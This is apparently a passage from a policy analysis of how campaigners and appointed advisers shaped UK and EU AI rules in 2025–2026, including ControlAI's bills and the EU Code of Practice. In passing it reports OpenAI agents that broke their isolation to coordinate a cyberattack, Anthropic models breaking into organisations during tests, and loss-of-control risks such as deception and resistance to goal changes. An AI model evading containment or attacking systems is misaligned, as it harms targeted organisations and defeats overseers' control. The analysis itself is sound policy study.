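In a letter dated 11 September, the day the government rejected the kill switch, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support Sobel's bill. They also asked him to use the UK's 2027 G20 presidency to build "a coalition of the willing" on superintelligence. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to Stan. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

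The supporters included Foster, who had thanked ControlAI in the Lords in January, and McDonnell, who had backed NC12. Adding up the supporters of each initiative would therefore count some people more than once.

The Commons listed the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. Press coverage does not make clear what happened that day, but MPs probably did not debate it. On 18 November, the announcement of Ben Lake's debate described it as the first in the Commons on regulating advanced AI, which would be an unlikely description if MPs had debated a ban on superintelligence five days earlier. Ten Minute Rule bills often end without a debate because other private members' bills have priority on Fridays.

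### What was under way before July

The government started work on the cyber bill long before the summer's incidents. The Commons held the bill's second reading on 6 January, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). Westminster Brief reports that by the Lords debate of 14 July, days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, ministers planned to regulate large data centres as essential services.

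Worry about AI and hacking was also growing. Security minister Dan Jarvis had asked leading AI companies to help build national cyber defences, according to a UK Government press release. Computer Weekly linked NC12 to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company said had found thousands of security vulnerabilities.

Lord Tarassenko used July's Hugging Face attack to argue for three amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and that 700 of the agents carried out the attack. Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations.

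Legislators proposed the shutdown power both before and after July, which allows a rough comparison. In the spring, 11 MPs backed it and ministers did not endorse it. In September, a similar proposal drew wide press coverage, and the government publicly rejected it within days. The incidents probably explain much of the extra attention, though an Anthropic researcher's warning about human extinction appeared in the same week. Clement-Jones was also better placed than Sobel, because the government has no majority in the Lords.

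The attention did not change ministers' answer on a shutdown power. Their wider position did change, as these statements from 2026 show.

| Date | What the government said or did |
|---|---|
| 29 January | Argued that leading in AI would keep Britain safest |
| 3 February | Promised to legislate "where necessary" |
| 16 July | Pointed to the AI Security Institute and a planned bill on regulation for growth |
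| 11 September | Rejected the shutdown power but said it was exploring "targeted interventions" |
| 12 October | Announced that it might strengthen the cyber bill against AI risks |
| 19 October | Proposed its own amendment on AI security incidents |

The July answer, from Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains no hint of the new powers over AI developers that ministers proposed three months later. ControlAI had been briefing legislators since 2024, so its campaign alone can't easily explain why ministers proposed them when they did.

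The incidents are a better explanation, but several other things had changed. Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members included Sobel, had called for an AI bill. In an open letter, 100 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had warned that AI-directed attacks would spread within months.

ControlAI may have contributed by having proposals ready. Without NC12, peers who wanted to respond to the Hugging Face attack would have had less to base an emergency power on. But they could have drafted one themselves, and an AI Kill Switch Act was already before the US Congress.

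### The government's own amendment

Besides the bill, the October announcement included plans for the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to work on responses to incidents involving autonomous agents, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The government would also look at ways for organisations to report near misses.

Accounts of the amendment differ. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a way for the government to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a much larger change that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the rules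 as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model.

Both accounts may be right, because a broad power can have a modest stated purpose. Smith objects that the government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which left Parliament perhaps one day to examine it. Opponents of regulation can also use research from the alignment community. Smith fears that companies will release models later in Britain, and she cites GovAI research that found developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US.

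Neither account mentions a shutdown power, precursors or superintelligence. The clause is closer to Tarassenko's interest in the AI Security Institute's powers than to anything ControlAI had drafted. It somewhat resembles the vaguer request for binding regulation in ControlAI's original statement, but Labour had already promised such regulation at the election.

Ministers had responded similarly to an outside amendment in March. Baroness Kidron, who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed making it illegal to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism. She cited tests in which eight out of ten chatbots would help plan attacks. The government opposed her amendment, but peers passed it by 203 votes to 148, de Wolfe reported in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Peers also backed a government amendment that gave ministers a broad power to change online safety law later.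 Kidron complained that the government's amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection".

Kidron's vote is a useful standard for judging ControlAI's campaign. January's two debates could not have produced such a result, because a question for short debate ends without a vote. The shutdown power had no similar success, and by November the ThoughtSpot executive was calling the proposal "gone". Kidron could point to products on the market that had failed a test, while campaigners against superintelligence were asking peers to act on a system that does not exist yet, although the July attack had reduced that disadvantage.

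The government has been more willing to fund the AI Security Institute than to accept the campaign's proposals. The Budget included £120 million for the institute, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

The cyber bill was not yet law at the end of November. MPs had considered the Lords' changes on 24 November, and peers were due to examine the Commons' response on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). After the bill passes, ministers plan to consult industry and make further regulations under the AI clause, so companies and campaigners will have another chance to influence what the clause requires.

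## Appointed advisers and outsiders compared

Ministers and the European Commission appoint some of the people who advise them on AI. These advisers have access that most campaigners lack, but ministers and the Commission set the questions, can ignore the answers and can close down the advisory body.

### Advisers to the UK government

The AI Council was the UK's first standing advisory committee on AI. Ministers set it up in 2019, mainly to help the AI industry grow, and its members came from business, universities and the public sector. It had no powers over companies and no right to see their unreleased models. In January 2021 it published a roadmap with 16 recommendations. The main one was that the government should write a national AI strategy, which the government published that September.

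This looks like a better result than any UK campaign group has achieved on AI, though officials probably wanted to write what the council asked for anyway. The strategy also contained a promise to take the long-term risk of "non-aligned" artificial general intelligence seriously. The roadmap had concentrated on skills, data and investment, so the promise probably came from somewhere else.

Council members could speak freely. In June 2023 Marc Warner, a member who ran the company Faculty AI, said publicly that governments might eventually have to ban some very powerful systems. The government disbanded the council that year, as the new AI taskforce became the centre of its policy.

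The taskforce had its own external advisory board from September 2023, which moved to the AI Safety Institute when the taskforce became the institute that November. Three of the seven members were national security officials, including the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Two others, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, the founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, were researchers worried about losing control of AI. The board gave them regular meetings with the people who brief prime ministers on threats to the country, which no campaign group could have arranged. But the board advised in private, so outsiders cannot compare what Bengio or Christiano asked for with what the taskforce did.

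The AI Security Institute, part of the technology department, is now the UK government's main source of technical advice on advanced AI. Its advice reaches the top of government, as Andy Burnham showed when he read its letter to MPs. But its researchers are civil servants, so they can't campaign for a law that their minister opposes.

Prime ministers have also had personal advisers on AI. Matt Clifford wrote an "AI opportunities" plan for Keir Starmer, and in January 2025 the government agreed to take forward all 50 of its recommendations. This is weak evidence of Clifford's influence, even though it is a near-perfect score by the standard of preference attainment, because Starmer wanted economic growth from AI and had commissioned the plan from someone who thought it was achievable. When Clifford left later that year, the role went to Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer.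 She had helped to found GovAI and had worked on governance at OpenAI, so a former outsider from the alignment community now advised the prime minister directly.

### The High-Level Expert Group and its red lines

The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI shows how little an appointment can achieve. The European Commission chose 52 people in June 2018 and asked them for ethics guidelines, then recommendations on policy and investment. In slides for a European Parliament event, one member, the University of Mainz philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), counted 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta, in the article *No red lines* on AlgorithmWatch's website, counted 26 members from companies and lobbying associations, half the group. Only four members were specialists in ethics.

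Metzinger was responsible for defining "red lines", or uses of AI that Europe should never allow, with Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando. They held several workshops and proposed banning citizen scoring, automatic identification by facial recognition, AI systems that conceal being AI, and research on autonomous weapons. Industry members pressed the group to delete the term "red lines". The final guidelines contain neither that term nor "non-negotiable", and refer instead to "concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh.

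The group also cut a section on long-term risks, in which Metzinger and others had warned that AI systems might one day become intelligent enough to act independently of people. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, so industry was not the main obstacle here. The published guidelines keep only a footnote, which mentions superintelligence as a possible long-term risk and adds that "many others consider this unrealistic".

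In his slides, Metzinger calls the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated", but the slides' timetable suggests another explanation. The group aimed for consensus at its meetings in early 2019, which made it easier to delete a passage than to add one. Metzinger needed nearly everyone to agree with him, while companies could use the consensus rule against the red lines and two professors could use it against a section on superintelligence.

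His account is also mostly that of the losing side. Klöver and Fanta drew on him and on Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, who blamed the deletion on the head of the trade association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment.

Metzinger did not resign, but he published an article about the guidelines in the week they came out, which Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces in part. He called the guidelines a compromise "of which I am not proud" and also the best in the world on their subject. He also made a charge of "ethics washing", which in the slides means organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation.

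Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, had no seat on the group that drafted the European Commission's ethics guidelines, but he tried to influence them through Metzinger, who was a member. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) describes how the two worked together on passages towards the end of the process. Metzinger could not get the other 51 members to accept their joint text, and none of it survived.

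Three of the four red lines later reappeared in some form in binding law. The AI Act bans social scoring, restricts live facial recognition by the police and requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines. It does not cover military AI. Metzinger may deserve a little of the credit, since the expert group's second report, in June 2019, recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. But digital rights groups and MEPs also campaigned for the same bans, much closer to the final vote.

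The Commission did not treat the group's advice as binding. When it published a white paper on AI in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained that it had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. The group's mandate ended that summer.

### The AI Act's two advisory bodies

The AI Act gave the EU permanent advisers. On 1 June 2026 the Commission appointed an advisory forum and a scientific panel, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

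The forum represents the interests of industry, universities and civil society. The Commission chose its 174 members from these groups, out of more than 700 applicants, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. Members serve for two years and give opinions when the Commission or the AI Board, which represents the member states, asks for them. The forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026).

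The Commission took nine months after applications closed to select the members of the EU AI Act Advisory Forum, a delay ECNL criticised in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). ECNL, which defends the legal rights of non-profits, has a member on the forum. Because of the delay, the forum did not exist while legislators were negotiating the AI Omnibus, the law that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Organisations registered as non-profit have 36 of the 174 seats, or 21%. ECNL fears the forum could become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses".

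The scientific panel is smaller and has some real powers. Its 60 experts advise the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The procedure runs as follows:

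1. Members suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, or that it meets the act's conditions for systemic risk even though its developer has not been treating it that way.
2. They write an alert that names the developer and sets out the facts and their reasons.
3. A simple majority approves it. If all 60 members vote, that means 31.
4. The AI Office may then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model and require changes. The Commission may also designate the model as posing systemic risk, which brings the stricter duties with it.

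An alert from the panel gives the AI Office grounds to act, but the panel can't force it to. A third of the panel's members, or 20, can also ask the Commission to request documents from a company, but the AI Office can refuse.

An outsider who has concerns about the same model can use the complaints tool that the Commission launched in July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The complaint would have to rely on public information or a leak, and it would not carry the authority of the 31 experts the Commission selected.

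The panel's membership shows most clearly how far the alignment community has moved into advisory posts since 2018. Its chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the founding executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its vice-chair is Nicolas Moës, who has led The Future Society, a non-profit on the EU lobbying register. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* also lists Bengio, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. At least ten of the 60 members have worked for organisations in the community.

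In 2019 a warning about superintelligence was kept only as a footnote. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models, whether developers can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself. The summer's security incidents gave any panel a reason to meet, but this one had members who had studied the problem for years. The Commission's page, last updated on 5 November, mentions no alert.

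Outsiders also tried to shape the panel before it existed. The Future of Life Institute submitted comments on the panel's design in November 2024, four months before the Commission published the detailed rules. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reported that those rules bar anyone who works for a model provider or has a contract with one. Safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind are therefore ineligible. It is less clear whether evaluators are eligible, because organisations such as Apollo Research test models in cooperation with the companies that build them. Members must publish declarations of interest, which critics can check.

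### Thirteen chairs and a thousand participants

The Code of Practice offers the closest comparison between appointees and outsiders, because both worked on the same text at the same time. According to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the AI Office first planned to draft it in private but opened the process after political and public pressure. Outsiders had therefore changed the procedure before drafting began.

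The AI Office appointed 13 academics and other experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Matthias Samwald, of the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on identifying and assessing risks. The other two groups covered companies' internal governance, and transparency and copyright. Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice* noted that three MEPs had questioned the timing of the appointments and the leaders' international expertise.

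The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that nearly 1,000 people joined the opening session on 30 September 2024. By then, the AI Office had collected more than 400 written contributions. The chairs published a first draft on 14 November and gave participants two weeks, until noon on 28 November, to comment in writing. They published two more drafts, in December and March, with a round of comments and online meetings after each.

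The developers of general-purpose models also met the chairs and vice-chairs in separate workshops, starting on 23 October, three weeks before the first draft. The European Commission explained that providers were the "main addressees" of the Code and so should be able to discuss it directly with the people writing it.

### The finding of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl published in April 2025, compared appointed advisers with outsiders. It used confidential lobbying papers and interviews with participants, many of them anonymous.

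About 350 organisations that did not build models had no access to the provider workshops, and sources said the AI Office never circulated the minutes it had promised. In the ordinary working groups, participants submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on each other's, and the AI Office normally took the ten with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or write in a chat, only respond with emojis.

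Participants also found it hard to organise. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants but never got one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and by then, according to one participant, the organisers were warning that only minor changes were possible.

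Google made the opposite complaint in January 2025, telling the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, because the companies invited to the workshops, a little over 30, were a small minority of participants but had far more contact with the chairs than anyone else. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw this arrangement as a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the AI Office to include civil society.

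The investigation's second complaint was about the consultants who helped run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another contractor, the think tank CEPS, had all the largest technology companies as corporate members. The consultants organised meetings and, according to sources, summarised written comments for the drafters, which would have given them some influence over which arguments the chairs noticed. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties were "not illegal" and not automatically a conflict of interest. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June.

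The finding about access is strong because the Commission itself announced and defended the workshops. The claim that this access weakened the Code needs evidence from the drafts.

### Loss of control and discrimination, from first draft to final text

Every draft listed systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The chairs included both loss of control and large-scale discrimination, a priority for rights groups, in the first list. Because both risks were added at the same time, what happened to them can be compared.

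| Text | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | On the list | On the list |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | On the list, as loss of human oversight | On the list, limited to illegal discrimination |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | On the list | Moved to risks "for potential consideration" |
| Final text, 10 July 2025 | One of four risks that developers must always assess | Not among the four, but developers must consider risks to fundamental rights |

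The first draft described loss of control in a single line. The final text defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists possible causes, such as deception and resistance to having its goals changed. These are standard terms in alignment research.

The appointed chairs can more plausibly claim credit for the detailed definition of the risk than for its inclusion. They drafted all four texts, and several of them, including Bengio and Anderljung, had worked on the problem. But the AI Act's Recital 110 already mentioned control and alignment with human intent, so any competent group of drafters would probably have listed the risk. An outsider who sent in a comment asking to keep the entry could claim very little credit.

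The opponents of keeping discrimination as a mandatory risk are easier to identify. After the second draft, Google and Microsoft each gave member states a paper arguing, in identical wording, that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should become an optional risk. The third draft made the change. This points to the companies' influence, whereas safety organisations mostly lack evidence of a specific request appearing in the next draft.

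This evidence isn't conclusive, because either of two other factors could have produced the change without the companies' papers. The American government was attacking European technology rules in the same weeks, and later sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The Commission had also promised to cut regulation.

Another possibility is that chairs who worried most about catastrophe cared less about discrimination and gave it up easily. The same chairs had put discrimination on the list in both of the first two drafts, which is evidence against this, but they may still have defended it less firmly under pressure.

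The change caused a public dispute. Eight current and former MEPs, including negotiators of the AI Act, wrote to the Commission on 25 March that they had never intended to make such assessments "entirely voluntary". Fortune reported that Brando Benifei and other negotiators met the AI Office's experts the same day, and that Benifei left hopeful. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on internal governance, said that the chairs looked forward to working with everyone on the final version. Reporters Without Borders left the process on 2 April, before the final version, and objected to the "exorbitant weight of industry", as De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*.

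Other critics stayed because they feared the text would be weaker if they left. One told the investigators that by taking part they let the AI Office "rubber stamp" the result. An appointed chair faces a similar choice, though her resignation would get more press coverage.

The final text partly reversed the March draft. Discrimination did not return to the compulsory list, but a developer must now consider several broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which its model poses. The MEPs' letter plausibly explains the change. The MEPs were outsiders to the drafting, but they had written the law that the chairs were interpreting, which gave them an authority few campaigners have.

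*EU unveils recommendations to rein in AI models* (AFP, 2025) reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had watered down the Code in the months before publication. The partial reversal gives the denial some support, but it is still hard to reconcile with the identical papers and the third draft, and the officials were describing their own conduct. Shortly before publication, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) claimed that a few American companies were getting privileged access to the last stage too.

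Each company could bargain with its signature, an advantage that neither the chairs nor the campaigners had. The Code is voluntary, and Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that it creates no new legal obligations. A Code that no large developer signed would have embarrassed the Commission. Meta threatened not to sign, and in the end it didn't. The chairs' job ended when they delivered the text, but the companies that signed now meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce, which discussed the safety chapter at its fourth meeting.

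Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that some participants praised the openness of the process as a whole but found the pace and technical detail a barrier. Both problems favour groups with specialist staff. A safety organisation that already employs people to study dangerous capabilities could write a useful comment in two weeks, while a small writers' association might need that time to understand the draft.

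### From outsider to appointee

Some of the people in these cases have been both outsiders and appointed advisers. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the UK taskforce in June 2023, he agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that built large models or safety tools for them. He had been free to invest in such companies while writing about the race between them.

The new job also changed what he could propose. His *Financial Times* essay had suggested moving the most dangerous research into a single secure facility under government control. As chair, he could hire researchers, which he could not have done as an essayist, and he built an organisation that tested other people's models with their permission. This was a much smaller idea, but the organisation existed within months, had a budget and continued after the prime minister who created it left office.

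His appointment doesn't prove that the essay persuaded ministers, since they may have picked him because they already agreed with him. Any count of an adviser's successes has the same problem, because governments tend to appoint people whose advice they expect to like.

Bengio has moved between outside advocacy and advisory posts more often. He signed the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, then joined the taskforce's board and took on the Bletchley summit's scientific report. He became a chair of the Code in 2024. In October 2025, after that work had finished, he signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The Commission appointed him to its scientific panel the following June.

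Bengio's public campaigning did not disqualify him from being a chair, and he did not give it up. But the Code could not contain a moratorium like the one in the pause letter, because the chairs were explaining how to comply with a law that allows companies to build very powerful models if they manage the risks. As a chair, he had far more control over the wording, but he was working on a much narrower subject than when he signed the letter and could ask for whatever he thought necessary.

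Others have also held several of these posts. Four of the Code's 13 chairs and vice-chairs now sit on the scientific panel: Bengio, Samwald, Anderljung and the law professor Céline Castets-Renard. If the panel advises the AI Office on whether a company has followed the Code, they will be judging compliance with a text they helped write. They know it better than anyone, but they also have a reason to defend it, and outsiders may be the first to notice where it has failed.

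Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is also on the panel's list, and the AI Office has named him its lead scientific adviser. The pool of experts is so small that the Commission would have trouble keeping its advisers, drafters and independent critics entirely separate.

### The two routes side by side

Neither route is better in every respect, and the same person can benefit from using both. The cases below are examples, and other advisers and campaigners have had different experiences.

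| | Appointed advisers | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The Code's chairs wrote every draft and met the model providers directly | Most participants in the Code sent questions through an app and could not unmute themselves |
| Duty to reply | The AI Office can refuse the scientific panel's request for company documents and need not act on its alerts | The UK government owed a reply to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, but not to Roman Yampolskiy, who gave it evidence |
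| Freedom to criticise | Metzinger attacked his own group's guidelines in the press, but scientific panel members must keep company information confidential | Reporters Without Borders walked out of the Code and said why |
| Speed | The advisory forum was still waiting for its members while legislators negotiated the AI Omnibus | The Future of Life Institute published its first paper on the AI Act within four months of the proposal |
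| Accountability | Scientific panel members publish their interests and serve fixed terms | ControlAI names the legislators who support it, but decides for itself what to publish about its briefings |
| Conflicts of interest | Hogarth agreed to give up holdings in AI developers when he became chair | Google and Microsoft lobbied on rules for their own products, and openly had an interest in the result |
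| Durability | The High-Level Expert Group lasted two years and the AI Council four | The Future of Life Institute has worked on the AI Act since 2021, for as long as donors pay for it |
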